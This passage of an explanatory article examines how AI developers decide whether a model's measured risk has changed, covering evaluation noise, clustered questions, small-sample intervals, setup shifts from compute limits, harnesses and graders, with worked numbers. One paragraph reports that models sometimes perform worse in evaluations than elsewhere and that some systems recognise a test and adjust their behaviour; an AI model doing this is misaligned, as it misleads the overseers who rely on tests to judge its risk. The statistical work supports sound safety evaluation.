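# Deciding whether an AI model's measured risk has changed when evaluation results are noisy, incomplete or late

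## What it means for a model's measured risk to change

AI developers test their models for dangerous abilities and tendencies, both before and after release. A typical test counts how often a model helps with harmful requests, or how many steps of a simulated cyberattack it completes. Once people are using a model, its developer also searches the logs and collects incident reports. Developers then compare the resulting numbers between the new model and the old one, or between this month and last month. When the numbers differ, someone has to decide whether the model has become more dangerous.

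Such numbers often change when the danger has not, and sometimes stay the same when it has. An evaluation is a test of what a model can do or tends to do, with a fixed scoring procedure. A baseline is the earlier result, or the expected level, that a developer compares a new result with.

### Risk, indicator and result

Most confusion about changes in risk arises because people use "risk" to mean three different things: harm in the world, the quantity a developer tracks as a stand-in for that harm, and the latest test result.

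The EU's AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity (European Commission, *Article 3*). Nobody can observe this quantity directly, because it depends on who uses the model, what they want, which safeguards are in place and what those users could have done without the model. Developers also have to choose which kind of risk they mean. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes absolute risk (all the direct risk from a system), marginal risk (the increase over what other available technology already allows) and residual risk (the increase that remains if nobody bypasses the safeguards).

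Developers therefore track measurable proxies for risk, such as a model's score on a set of tasks. In *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) call these key risk indicators and distinguish them from the risk tolerance, the level of risk that must not be exceeded. In their hypothetical example, the indicator is a score of 60% on Cybench, a set of cybersecurity tasks, and the tolerance is a limit on the yearly chance of economic damage on the scale of $500 million. Only a chain of expert estimates connects the two, and Campos and colleagues acknowledge that such links are still hard to draw. Indicators can also come from outside the laboratory, such as incidents in usage logs or a rise in criminals' use of language models.

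The observed result is what the indicator showed on one occasion, with one set of questions. NIST's *New Report* (2026), a summary of work at the US standards institute, also distinguishes "benchmark accuracy", a model's performance on exactly the questions in the test, from "generalized accuracy", its performance across the wider set of similar questions. Two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. Generalized accuracy is usually what matters for risk, because people who misuse a model do not pick their requests from the test.

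Ordinary safety scores are far from the legal definition of risk. In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks (standard evaluations that many developers share). They found that 79% rely mainly or only on the proportion of passes and failures, and that only 36 distinguish between levels of severity. A typical score therefore doesn't measure how bad the harm would be, and it measures probability only on the test's own prompts.

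### When the score and the risk come apart

A score can fall without any increase in risk. In the system card for GPT-5.5 (the safety report published with the model), OpenAI reported that the share of acceptable answers in its "hate" category had dropped to 0.868. OpenAI traced the drop to requests to translate text containing disallowed content. Its policies allow such translations, but the scoring had counted them as failures.

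A less clear case appears in OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026), which covers a faster model related to that one. On difficult prompts about sexual content, the share of acceptable answers fell from 0.857 for the previous model to 0.806, a statistically significant drop. But OpenAI runs these tests without the product's safeguards, which include an extra one to keep graphic erotic content from users. The model's behaviour probably changed. How much the risk to users changed depends on that extra safeguard, which the tests don't measure.

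Risk can also rise under a motionless score, most simply because more people use the model, or use it differently. Yu and colleagues propose a rough correction for this:

estimated frequency per request = (1 − refusal rate) × share of real requests that are of this kind

They apply the formula to Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, using shares taken from a collection of real chatbot conversations. The model's refusal rates were similar, at 97.8% for self-harm requests and 95.1% for hateful ones, but self-harm requests made up about 5 in 10,000 real requests and hateful ones about 14 in 10,000. Multiplying each share by the model's failure rate gives about 0.00001 harmful answers per request for self-harm and 0.00007 for hate, a sixfold difference. At ten million requests a day, the model would give about 700 harmful answers to hateful requests. At twenty million, it would give about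 1,400 at the same refusal rate. These estimates assume that real requests are about as hard to refuse as those in the test, which may well be false. The number of requests, or hours of use, in which incidents could have occurred is called exposure, and test scores don't measure it.

Removing a safeguard has the same effect. If a developer tests the model without its safeguards, as OpenAI does here, switching off a filter in the product removes a protection for users but doesn't change the test result.

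Some tests are saturated, meaning that nearly every model passes them. Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026), in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, examined four sets of harmful prompts from a widely used safety suite. On three of them, the average pass rate across the tested models was between 0.92 and 0.94, with almost every model passing almost every item. Such a test would still detect a collapse in a model's pass rate, but it is nearly useless for detecting that a model has become a little more willing to help with cleverly disguised requests, because it contains so few requests on which models differ.

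The fourth set, HarmBench, had a pass rate of 0.67, which left more room for scores to rise, but its 400 prompts mix direct harmful requests, requests buried in longer scenarios and requests for copyrighted text. Stewart and colleagues found that no single underlying tendency to refuse explains how models answer them. If a new version refused ten more copyright requests than the old one and ten fewer requests about chemical or biological harm, its total score would be the same, but few people would say the risk had stayed the same.

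A test can miss a change in risk because it doesn't cover the relevant behaviour. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a study in which researchers further trained language models to sound warm. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice, yet their benchmark scores stayed close to those of more reliable models. Repeating the test would not have revealed the problem, because a benchmark can reproduce the same score while systematically leaving out part of what it is meant to measure, as *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) points out. The *International AI Safety Report* adds that models sometimes perform worse in evaluations than elsewhere, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* notes that some recent systems recognise a test and adjust their behaviour to it. That adjustment alone could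 in principle give a more dangerous successor the same score as its predecessor.

### Four explanations for a movement

Suppose the observed result does differ from the baseline. The difference has four possible explanations, and several may be at work at once.

Noise is the variation that would appear if a developer tested the same model again in the same way. Some of it arises because the model may answer the same question differently each time. If the aim is to learn about similar questions in general, the selection of questions adds more, which Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024) calls the "luck of the draw". Results with a lot of noise are volatile. For example, OpenAI tested GPT-5.5 Instant against jailbreaks (prompts built to get around a model's safeguards) and expected the result to vary more when the simulated attacker had a larger budget. It described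 the whole set of results, including a decline from the previous model, as "directional rather than definitive".

An apparent decline can also disappear. In March 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-5.3 Instant System Card* reported a regression on graphic violence with "low statistical significance". Two months later, in what appears to be the same category renamed "gore", the same model scored 0.867, above both of its predecessors (0.844 and 0.766). Noise is the obvious explanation, but the models may also have changed in between, since OpenAI compares their latest versions.

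A setup shift is a lasting difference between results caused by a change in the test, such as when the developer rewords an instruction, gives the model more time or replaces the program that grades the answers. According to *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026), trivial changes like these can easily flip a reported result. Repeating the test averages out noise but doesn't remove a setup shift, because the shift affects every repetition. This is one reason the *Singapore Consensus* calls for evaluation reports to record the system version, test environment, success criteria and elicitation procedure, meaning what testers did to get the model to show its full ability.

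Incomplete or delayed results can change a model's measured risk even when its actual risk stays the same. A result is incomplete when part of the planned evidence is missing. If a crash leaves 60 of 400 requests unscored, and long, difficult requests crashed most often, the remaining 340 are an easier test. A result is delayed when the evidence exists, or soon will, but has not been recorded. A developer might count 12 incidents for September on October 1 and 20 for the same month by Christmas. Anyone who compared the early count with a complete count for August could see an improvement that never happened.

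The remaining possibility is real change, meaning that whatever the indicator tracks is now different. The cause may be a new version of the model, but *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* (Xie, 2026) lists several other causes that can act after release, including a different population of users, new documents for the model to search, and people deliberately trying to make it misbehave. A model's rate of unsafe answers can therefore change permanently even if the developer doesn't change the model.

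### Two versions and 400 requests

In an invented example, a developer tests two versions of a model on the same list of 400 misuse requests, which is also the number of prompts in HarmBench. Version A complies with 24 of them, or 6%, and version B complies with 36, or 9%. The developer wants to know whether the risk has risen.

This increase may seem alarming because failures rose by half, or minor because the rise is only twelve requests out of 400. Statisticians begin with a null hypothesis, the assumption that there is no real difference. Here the null hypothesis is that both versions have the same underlying compliance rate and that noise produced the gap. The p-value is the probability of a gap at least that large if the null hypothesis is true. When it is small, by convention below 0.05, researchers call the difference statistically significant.

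The p-value is not the probability that the null hypothesis is true, and a small p-value does not show that the model caused the difference. If the developer changed the grading program between A and B, the difference could be highly significant and have nothing to do with the model.

A confidence interval is often more useful because it shows how large the change might be. It is a range around the estimate, computed so that it would contain the true value in a stated share of many repetitions, usually 95%. Its width depends on the standard error, which is the typical distance between an estimate and the true value due to noise. A 95% interval usually extends about two standard errors to either side of the estimate. If the interval for the three-point gap between A and B ran from slightly below zero to well above it, the data would be consistent with anything from a small improvement to a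 serious deterioration.

A developer can make two kinds of error: a false alarm, which is concluding that risk has changed when it has not, and a missed change, which is failing to conclude that risk has changed when it has. A test's power is the probability that it detects a real change of a given size. A test with 80% power to detect a rise from 6% to 9% will miss one such rise in five.

A change in a model's score can be real but "not significant" if the test has too little power to detect it. In the GPT-5.5 Instant card, the score for hate fell from 0.904 to 0.827, which was not a significant difference, while a smaller fall for sexual content was significant. This can happen because significance depends not only on the size of the fall but also on how many prompts a category has and how the two models' failures overlap. OpenAI describes the new model as "comparable" to the old one wherever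 the difference is not significant, but with few prompts, a real and sizeable decline would often count as "comparable" too.

Both errors are harmful. Gekker and colleagues point out that failing to identify a dangerous capability may lead to decisions with serious consequences for safety, such as releasing a model without the protection it needs. An evaluation that is too strict leads to needless limits on development and use, and people may stop trusting it by the time a real danger appears. With the same 400 requests and the same analysis, a developer can reduce one error only by increasing the other, because demanding stronger evidence before acting prevents some false alarms but misses more real changes. More data can reduce both. The threshold for action should depend on how much harm each error would do.

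The counts of 24 and 36 don't establish that version B is riskier than version A. Version A might comply with 31 requests if the developer tested it again. Someone may have changed the instructions between the two tests, or some of A's answers may still be ungraded. If the rise is real, it shows only that B complies with more of the 400 chosen requests. Whether more people come to harm depends on how often users send similar requests, how many of the answers get past the filters, and what a person could do with the twelve extra answers.

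## Random variation in a single evaluation result

Version A complied with 24 of the 400 misuse requests, or 6%. When a test scores each answer as pass or fail, the usual formula for the standard error needs only that rate and the number of requests, n:

standard error = √(rate × (1 − rate) / n) = √(0.06 × 0.94 / 400) ≈ 0.012

The standard error is 1.2 percentage points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side, so it runs from about 3.7% to 8.3%. Version B's 9% lies outside this interval, but that alone doesn't show that B is worse, because B's result also has random error.

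Published charts often make results look more precise than this. Arawjo complains in *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors* that AI companies' error bars, when they include them, usually extend only one standard error in each direction and often have no label. Bars of that length cover the true value only about 68% of the time. For version A, the bar would run from 4.8% to 7.2%, and a reader who mistook it for a 95% interval would think the test almost twice as precise as it is.

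The formula assumes that the requests are independent and numerous enough for a normal distribution to describe the error. Safety tests often violate one or both assumptions. The formula also combines two sources of noise that have to be reduced in different ways.

### Questions and repeated runs

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test as a random draw from a much larger set of possible questions. Each question has its own average score, which is what the model would get over very many attempts. These averages differ because some questions are harder than others, and the variance between them is the between-question variance. The model's answer to any one question also varies from attempt to attempt. The average size of that variation is the within-question variance. If testers run each of n questions K times and average everything, then

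variance of the score = (between + within / K) / n

and the standard error is the square root of this. More questions reduce both parts. More runs reduce only the second.

A single run of version A isn't enough to work out how large each part is, because with pass-or-fail scores the two parts always add up to 0.06 × 0.94, or 0.0564. The table shows three invented patterns of behaviour that would each produce a 6% compliance rate.

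| Pattern | Between | Within | Standard error, 1 run | Standard error, 10 runs | Requests with at least one success in 5 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 requests always succeed, 376 never do | 0.0564 | 0 | 1.2 points | 1.2 points | 6% |
| 40 requests succeed 60% of the time, 360 never do | 0.0324 | 0.0240 | 1.2 points | 0.9 points | 10% |
| All 400 requests succeed 6% of the time | 0 | 0.0564 | 1.2 points | 0.4 points | 27% |

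In the first pattern, repeating the test wastes money. In the second, even an unlimited number of runs would leave a standard error of 0.9 points, while running 800 different requests once each would reduce it to 0.84. For a fixed number of answers, new requests are never worse than repeats and usually better. Repeats are still popular because they take only computing time, whereas someone has to write and check new requests.

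Miller works through a case in which question difficulty is spread evenly from impossible to trivial. Compared with a single run, two runs cut the variance by a third, four runs cut it by half, and no number of runs can cut it by more than two thirds. He also warns against treating repeated answers as separate questions. A developer who ran version A ten times and entered the 4,000 answers into the simple formula as if they were independent would get a standard error of 0.4 points whichever pattern was true. In the first pattern, the true standard error is three times as large.

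Another reason to repeat runs, apart from precision, is that people who want harmful help can ask again. The last column of the table shows that with five tries they would succeed on 6% of the requests in the first pattern and 27% in the third, though both models have the same score.

Testers can remove within-question variation entirely by using the probability that the model assigns to the answer as the score, which is one of two methods Miller discusses. This works when the answer is a single token (a word or piece of a word), as in multiple-choice questions, but not when the model writes a long answer or carries out a simulated attack.

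The other way is to lower the temperature, which controls how random the choice of each token is. Miller advises against it. In his example, a model answers true-or-false questions, and its chance of being right is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across the questions. At temperature 0 it always gives its more likely answer, so every question becomes a certain pass or a certain failure. This triples the variance between questions from 1/12 to 1/4, and repeating each question no longer reduces the noise. A lower temperature may also change the average score, in which case the result no longer reflects the model as people use it.

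### How much repeated runs differ

The largest measurement of run-to-run noise comes from coding. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) tested AI agents on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software problems to fix. The agents used three models whose weights anyone can download, each with two scaffolds (the software that lets a model use tools) and at two temperatures. Each of the twelve combinations was run ten times on every problem, for a total of 60,000 runs.

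Within a combination, the best and worst of the ten scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. The best and worst of ten results usually lie about three standard deviations apart, and the standard deviations here were smaller, at 0.7 to 1.8 points. A developer who ran each version once could still easily see a two-point "improvement" between two copies of the same model. Bjarnason and colleagues estimate that, at a typical noise level, detecting a real two-point gain takes about nine runs of each agent, and detecting a one-point gain takes 36.

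Results still varied at temperature 0, with standard deviations between 1.0 and 1.8 points, because small numerical differences in how the hardware processes requests can change a token. On one task, two runs of the same model matched for 93 tokens before one continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". The first run searched a single file, put its change in the wrong place and failed, while the second searched the whole directory and solved the problem.

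Run-to-run noise is only part of the uncertainty. One of the models, DeepSWE-preview, averaged 31.4% with the simpler scaffold, with a standard deviation of 1.0 point between runs. At that rate, the simple formula gives a standard error of 2.1 points for one run of 500 tasks. Because variances add, run-to-run noise accounts for about a quarter of the total variance (1.0² out of 2.1²), and the choice of tasks accounts for the rest. Averaging ten runs would therefore reduce the standard error only from 2.1 points to about 1.8. With the other scaffold, run-to-run noise accounts for about half of the variance by the same calculation.

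All three models are well behind today's best, and a model that solves nearly everything has less room to vary. But later tests of agents are also very noisy, mostly on tasks near the limit of what a model can do. *AgentLens* (2026) ran one configuration of GLM-5.1, a mid-range model, five times. The overall score had a standard deviation of only 0.94 on a 100-point scale, but the model gave mixed results on 16 of the 32 test items. It passed 15 items every time and failed one every time. *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which has agents carry out office work in real business software, describes a task on which one model's score ranged from 0 to 0.679, although the testers reset the software to the same state before each run.

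In tests of safety behaviour, results for individual prompts also vary more than the totals. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) tested several models on the same harmful prompts, using different temperatures and random seeds (the numbers that start the random choices). For 24.9% of prompts on average, a model refused under some settings and complied under others. This figure overstates random variation because changing the temperature changes the test.

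*Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) gives a lower estimate for a setup in which the prompts stayed the same and the model always output its most likely token. Between runs, 1.0% to 4.3% of the verdicts flipped. Most flips cancelled out, but the main measure of harm still varied by 0.01 to 0.06 over four to eight repetitions.

*SkillSafetyBench* (2026), which tests attacks on agents through their add-on skills, reports a more reassuring result. It ran 60 of its 155 cases three times and found the overall attack success rate relatively stable. In 27 of 30 risk categories, the number of successful attacks varied by at most one. But each category averages only two of the repeated cases, so a difference of one is proportionally large. A single run is therefore not enough to trust a category's score, though it may be enough for the overall rate.

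Stability figures can also overstate how stable a score is. *When No Benchmark Exists* (2026) ran a safety-scoring tool ten times per model and measured how far the average of fewer runs lay from the ten-run average. For safe models, the typical gap fell from 8.3 points with one run to 0.9 with nine, and the paper concludes that ten runs determine the score to within about one point. But the nine runs are also part of the ten-run average. If the runs are independent, that overlap alone makes the gap about nine times smaller, which matches the reduction the paper found. The same figures imply that a ten-run average typically lies about 2.8 points from the score that unlimited runs would give. The tool can still support a claim about a 20-point difference between models, but a claim about a 5-point difference is much less secure.

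### Requests that come in groups

Suppose that the author of the 400 requests wrote 40 originals and reworded each one ten times. A model that refuses one version of a request will probably refuse the other nine, so the ten answers carry less information than ten unrelated ones. Survey statisticians measure the loss with the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × r

In this formula, m is the number of questions in a group and r is the correlation between answers in the same group, from 0 (no connection) to 1 (always the same). With groups of ten and a correlation of 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8. The 400 requests give about as much information as 400 / 2.8 = 143 independent ones. The standard error grows by the square root of 2.8, from 1.2 to 2.0 points, and version A's interval widens to about 2.1% to 9.9%, which now includes version B's 9%.

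Repeated runs are a special case in which the answers to the same request form a group, such as a group of ten for ten answers. The design effect then gives the same result as the formula with K.

Testers don't have to guess r if they have the individual answers. Miller recommends clustered standard errors, which estimate the effect from the data:

clustered variance = ordinary variance + (1/n²) × the sum, over all ordered pairs of different answers in the same group, of the product of their distances from the mean

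If the answers in a group tend to be above or below average together, the products are mostly positive and the variance rises. Miller applied the correction to results from Anthropic models. On DROP, which has several questions about each passage, the standard error tripled from 0.44 to 1.34. On MGSM, which contains each mathematics problem in several languages, it nearly doubled. On RACE-H, another reading test, it rose by only 10%. He recommends reporting the number of groups next to the number of questions, so that readers can see how much independent evidence there is.

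A test score can vary much more from one draw of problems to the next when many of the problems are variants of one another. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured this with a small mathematics model on GSM-Symbolic, a set of school mathematics problems made by filling templates with different names and numbers. On tests of 100 problems, the standard deviation of the score was 2.7 points when every problem came from a different template and 9.2 points when the test used ten variants of each of ten templates. Ordinary 95% intervals were almost as wide for one kind of test as for the other, so on the tests with ten templates they contained the true score only 51% of the time.

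The correlation was about 0.74 between variants of the same mathematics template and about 0.035 between SWE-bench tasks from the same software project. Version A's standard error would be 3.3 points if its groups had the templates' correlation and 1.4 points if they had the software projects'. Reworded misuse requests look more like the template variants, but neither figure comes from a safety test, so a developer would have to measure the correlation on its own requests.

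Clustered standard errors need many groups to be reliable. Qiu drew tests of 40 SWE-bench tasks from only two projects and computed intervals by resampling whole projects, a method closely related to Miller's. The nominal 95% intervals contained the true score 53% of the time, because two projects are too few to show how much projects differ.

He solves this by estimating r from earlier results, such as other systems' scores on the same test, and widening the ordinary interval by a factor of the square root of the design effect. On tests drawn from few sources, this brought coverage back to between 93% and 98%. A developer that has kept the individual answers of previous models can do the same. But the correlation varied between systems, so a value estimated from other systems works better for a typical model than for an unusual one.

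### Which accuracy the interval describes

All these calculations treat the questions as a sample. This is right for estimating generalized accuracy (on similar questions in general) but not benchmark accuracy (on exactly the test's own questions). *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), the full NIST report known as AI 800-3, shows how to estimate both.

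The score is about the same for benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy, but the intervals differ. If the question list is fixed, the choice of questions adds no variance, so the between-question part drops out and the variance is only within / (K × n). In the second pattern of the table, version A's standard error for benchmark accuracy would be 0.8 points after one run and 0.2 after ten. For generalized accuracy it would be 1.2 and 0.9. The common method of dividing the standard deviation of the scores by √n therefore gives intervals that are valid for generalized accuracy but too wide for benchmark accuracy. A developer needs at least two runs of each question to calculate the narrower interval, because one run isn't enough to separate the two kinds of variance.

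Keller and colleagues also test a generalized linear mixed model, a method that is common in other sciences but rare in AI evaluation. In its simplest form it assumes that

log-odds of a correct answer = the AI model's ability − the question's difficulty

where the log-odds is the logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. The method treats the difficulties as random draws from a distribution and estimates how widely they spread. The researchers fitted such models to the answers of 22 leading language models on three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (hard science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning puzzles) and Global-MMLU Lite (general knowledge in many languages). The estimates of generalized accuracy were close to the simple averages, and their intervals were narrower. The extra precision depends on extra assumptions, and if difficulties don't follow the assumed distribution,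 the narrow interval may be wrong. NIST says that the method offers some ways to check this.

The mixed model also shows where the noise comes from. A group of language models averaged roughly 83% on each of two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, one about small tables of data and the other about whether an argument is logically valid. Compared with the argument task, the models answered each table question more consistently from run to run, but their scores varied more between questions. This difference isn't visible in the two averages, but it means that more runs would help more with the argument task and more questions would help more with the table task.

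A claim about risk nearly always requires generalized accuracy, with its wider interval, because real misuse isn't limited to the requests in the benchmark. Benchmark accuracy is enough if the benchmark contains every case that matters, or if the purpose is narrower, such as checking whether a software update has changed the model's answers to a fixed list of requests.

Even the wider interval understates the uncertainty, because it is calculated as if the test requests were drawn at random from all similar requests. No developer chooses them that way. Staff write the requests or copy them from an older benchmark, and the interval doesn't account for the error that results if they leave out a whole type of request.

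### Tests with few questions

Tests of dangerous abilities are often small, because each task needs expert authors and a single attempt by an agent can be expensive. The normal approximation, which the central limit theorem (CLT) justifies for large samples, is least reliable for these small tests. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) measured how badly it fails. They drew 100 true success rates at random between 0 and 1, and for each rate they simulated 200 tests at each of four sizes: 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions. They then counted how often each kind of interval contained the true rate.

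With 100 questions, intervals meant to contain the true success rate 95% of the time did so 92.5% of the time, and smaller tests did worse. The 92.5% figure is an average over all success rates, and the approximation is worst near 0% and 100%, where safety test results tend to sit. If a model's true failure rate is 1%, for example, a 100-question test has a 37% chance (0.99 to the power of 100) of showing no failures. The formula then gives a standard error of zero and an interval from 0% to 0%, so its intervals miss the true rate at least 37% of the time.

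The alternatives are easy to use. Bowyer and colleagues recommend either the Wilson interval, a formula from 1927 that stays between 0% and 100%, or a simple Bayesian interval. The Bayesian method starts with a prior, a distribution that describes what the tester believes before seeing any data, and updates it with the results. If the prior makes all failure rates equally likely, S failures in N trials give a beta distribution with parameters 1 + S and 1 + N − S, and the interval is the middle 95% of that distribution. Another option, the "exact" Clopper–Pearson interval, contains the true rate at least 95% of the time but is usually wider than necessary.

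For one failure in 20 trials, the normal approximation gives an interval of −4.6% to 14.6%, which includes impossible negative rates and has too low an upper limit. The Wilson interval is 0.9% to 23.6%. For version A, with 24 failures in 400 trials, the Wilson interval is 4.1% to 8.8%, slightly higher than the normal approximation's 3.7% to 8.3%.

Miller recommends the normal formula and Bowyer and colleagues argue against it, mostly because they are considering tests of different sizes. Miller writes about tests with many questions and suggests that new ones should have at least 1,000. Bowyer and colleagues accept the formula for thousands of questions but object to using it for tens or hundreds. The alternatives perform just as well on large tests, so there is little reason not to use them for tests of any size. Correct intervals are harder to get when questions are grouped. In the simulations,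 clustered standard errors also failed on small tests, and only a Bayesian model that included the groups gave correct intervals at every size.

*HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, presents software for analysing AI evaluations with hierarchical Bayesian models, which it recommends even when an evaluation has fewer than 20 data points. Such a model treats the scores in different subject areas as related. If there are only ten results for one type of cyberattack, the model also uses results for other types to estimate that score, which moves the estimate some way towards the group average. Statisticians call this partial pooling. It makes estimates from small samples less erratic, because an extreme score from ten trials is often partly luck.

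Pooling can also change what the overall score means. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an older Anthropic model, scored about 47% on 1,257 coding questions and 84% on 6,768 reasoning questions. The average over all the answers is about 78%, mainly because there were more reasoning questions. The hierarchical model estimates overall performance at about 66%, midway between the two areas. Which figure is better depends on whether the two areas should count equally, which isn't a statistical question.

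Partial pooling can understate a serious risk, a problem Luettgau and colleagues don't dwell on. If a model is safe in nine areas and dangerous in the tenth, and there are few data on the tenth, pooling will pull the tenth area's alarming score towards the safe ones. The prior affects how strong this pull is. Luettgau and colleagues answer the complaint that priors are subjective by pointing out that the analyst has to state them, so others can criticise them, but this helps only if someone does. A cautious developer would show the unpooled result for each severe kind of harm next to the pooled one, and check whether a different prior changes the conclusion.

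### When a test finds no failures

When testing for the worst kinds of misuse, a developer hopes to see no failures. Suppose a model refuses all 300 requests in a test. If its true failure rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^300, which is about 5% when p is 1%. The result therefore rules out failure rates above about 1% with 95% confidence, but it doesn't rule out any lower rate.

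The same calculation for other sample sizes gives a rule of thumb, often called the rule of three:

upper limit on the failure rate ≈ 3 / number of trials

Showing that a failure rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 trials without a failure, and showing that it is below 0.01% takes about 30,000. These are large numbers for a test that uses human experts or expensive agents, but small compared with the number of requests a popular product receives. If users sent 100,000 requests of the tested kind, a model that had no failures in 300 trials could still fail on 1,000 of them.

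The rule assumes independent trials, so grouped and repeated requests matter here too. If the 300 requests were 30 originals in ten wordings each, with a correlation of 0.2, they would be worth about 107 independent requests and the upper limit would rise to 2.8%. The developer would have to get that correlation from another source, because it can't be estimated from a test in which every result is the same. If the 300 trials were 75 requests run four times each, the limit could be as high as 4%, because some models might fail every time on a few requests and never on the rest.

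Repeats are even less informative about a single request. *V³AST-Bench* (2026), a safety test for coding agents, runs each attack four times and reports how often an attack succeeds at least once in one, two, three or four attempts. It warns that no successes in four attempts don't prove that an agent is reliably safe against that attack. An attack that works half the time has a one in sixteen chance of failing four times in a row. With 95% confidence, four failed attempts rule out only success rates above 53%.

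## Changes in the test setup that look like changes in the model

The 95% interval around version A's 6% makes no allowance for a change in the test. Suppose the developer installs new testing software before it tests version B, and this software raises any model's compliance rate by two points. Each new score then has three parts:

observed score = rate on the old setup + setup shift + noise

Testing with more requests reduces noise but doesn't remove a difference caused by the setup. If the same model complies with 6% of requests on the old setup and 8% on the new one, a 95% interval from 400 requests on the new setup will include 6% about 69% of the time. With 1,600 requests, it will include 6% about 16% of the time, and with 6,400, almost never. A larger test therefore makes the developer more likely to mistake the effect of the new setup for a riskier model.

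### Computing resources

Anthropic found such a shift when its scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test in which AI agents write and run programs, didn't match the public leaderboard. *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (Anthropic, 2026) attributes the mismatch to how the two systems enforced limits on memory and processing power. The test's makers recommend how much of each a task should get. Anthropic's system shut a task down as soon as it exceeded that amount, even for a moment, while the leaderboard's system tolerated brief excesses.

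Anthropic ran the same Claude model on the same tasks under six resource settings, from a strict limit to no limit. The share of tasks that failed through infrastructure errors fell from 5.8% under the strict limit to 2.1% when tasks could use three times the recommended resources, and to 0.5% with no limit. The model's score was 6 percentage points higher with no limit than under the strict one (p < 0.01), a larger difference than often separates the top models on such leaderboards.

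Fewer crashes explain only part of the rise in the score. Between the strict limit and three times the recommended resources, errors fell by 3.7 points but the score rose by only about 2, which Anthropic couldn't distinguish from noise (p = 0.40). Most of the tasks that crashed would have failed anyway. With no limit, errors fell by only another 1.6 points, but the score rose by almost 4 more because the agents could now use methods that need a lot of memory. On one statistics task, some models begin by installing a large set of data-science tools. Under a tight limit, they run out of memory before they start writing the solution, while models that program the mathematics from scratch can still succeed. The memory limit can therefore change which of two models scores higher.

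Anthropic advises readers to doubt leaderboard gaps below 3 points until they know that the setups match, because moderate differences in resources changed scores by almost 2 points, on top of 1 or 2 points of ordinary sampling error. This is a rule of thumb for coding tests, and 3 points is too low a threshold if the setups differ as much as Anthropic's two extremes. The shift may be smaller on less demanding tests. On SWE-bench, five times the memory raised scores by only 1.54 points. The effect went in the same direction for several Anthropic models, but the company hasn't rigorously tested other developers' models.

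Some differences in setup are hard even to record. Anthropic's staff noticed that pass rates varied with the time of day but didn't measure by how much. The rates probably varied because the model responds more slowly when many people are using it.

### The software around the model

Changing the scaffold can shift scores much further. Epoch AI, a research organisation, found that switching scaffolds changed scores on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking.

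Scores shifted even more on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games that come without instructions. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, published two headline scores for OpenAI's flagship model on the same day in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The model scored 62.7% with the Standard harness (another word for scaffold), in which it carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. It scored 99.9% with the Provider Adapter, which also preserves its hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condenses long histories.

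The headline scores also differ in reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model thinks before it acts. The 62.7% used the maximum and the 99.9% used "high". ARC Prize's full results allow a comparison at equal effort:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
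| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |

The gap between the two harnesses' scores more than doubles from the top of the table to "low", so adding a fixed number of points would not convert one harness's scores to the other's.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had described the likely cause in July. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the record of a game passed 175,000 characters, so the model had to work out the game again at each move. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the dropped messages with summaries, an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, went from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games. OpenAI measured this itself and had an interest in a higher score, but ARC Prize's results for Astra suggest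 the same effect.

ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare companies because it treats every model alike. OpenAI recommends the settings used in its own products because they match real use. OpenAI's argument seems stronger for judging how dangerous a model is, since people who misuse a model will use whatever the product offers. Judging whether risk has changed, however, requires testing both models on the same harness.

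Much of the press coverage compared scores from different harnesses, setting Astra's 99.9% against GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% on the Standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* says the outlet's own launch coverage made this mistake. Astra scored 62.7% on the Standard harness, so the improvement there was 55 points, not 92.

The service that hosts a model is also part of the setup. Epoch AI tested several openly available models through different hosting companies, keeping everything else the same, and the scores differed for every model. Some hosts cut answers short or returned empty ones. In one case the setting for reasoning effort never reached the model, so all three effort levels performed alike. Hosts also ran a recently released model noticeably worse than established ones. A new model can therefore look weaker than its predecessor because the hosts haven't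 fixed their bugs yet.

### Graders, formulas and answer keys

Many tests use a second language model to grade the answers, and Epoch AI warns that the choice of this model can have a sizeable effect on the score. In a test of harmful requests, a grader can miss answers that comply, or wrongly flag refusals as compliance:

measured rate = true rate × share of compliant answers caught + (1 − true rate) × share of refusals wrongly flagged

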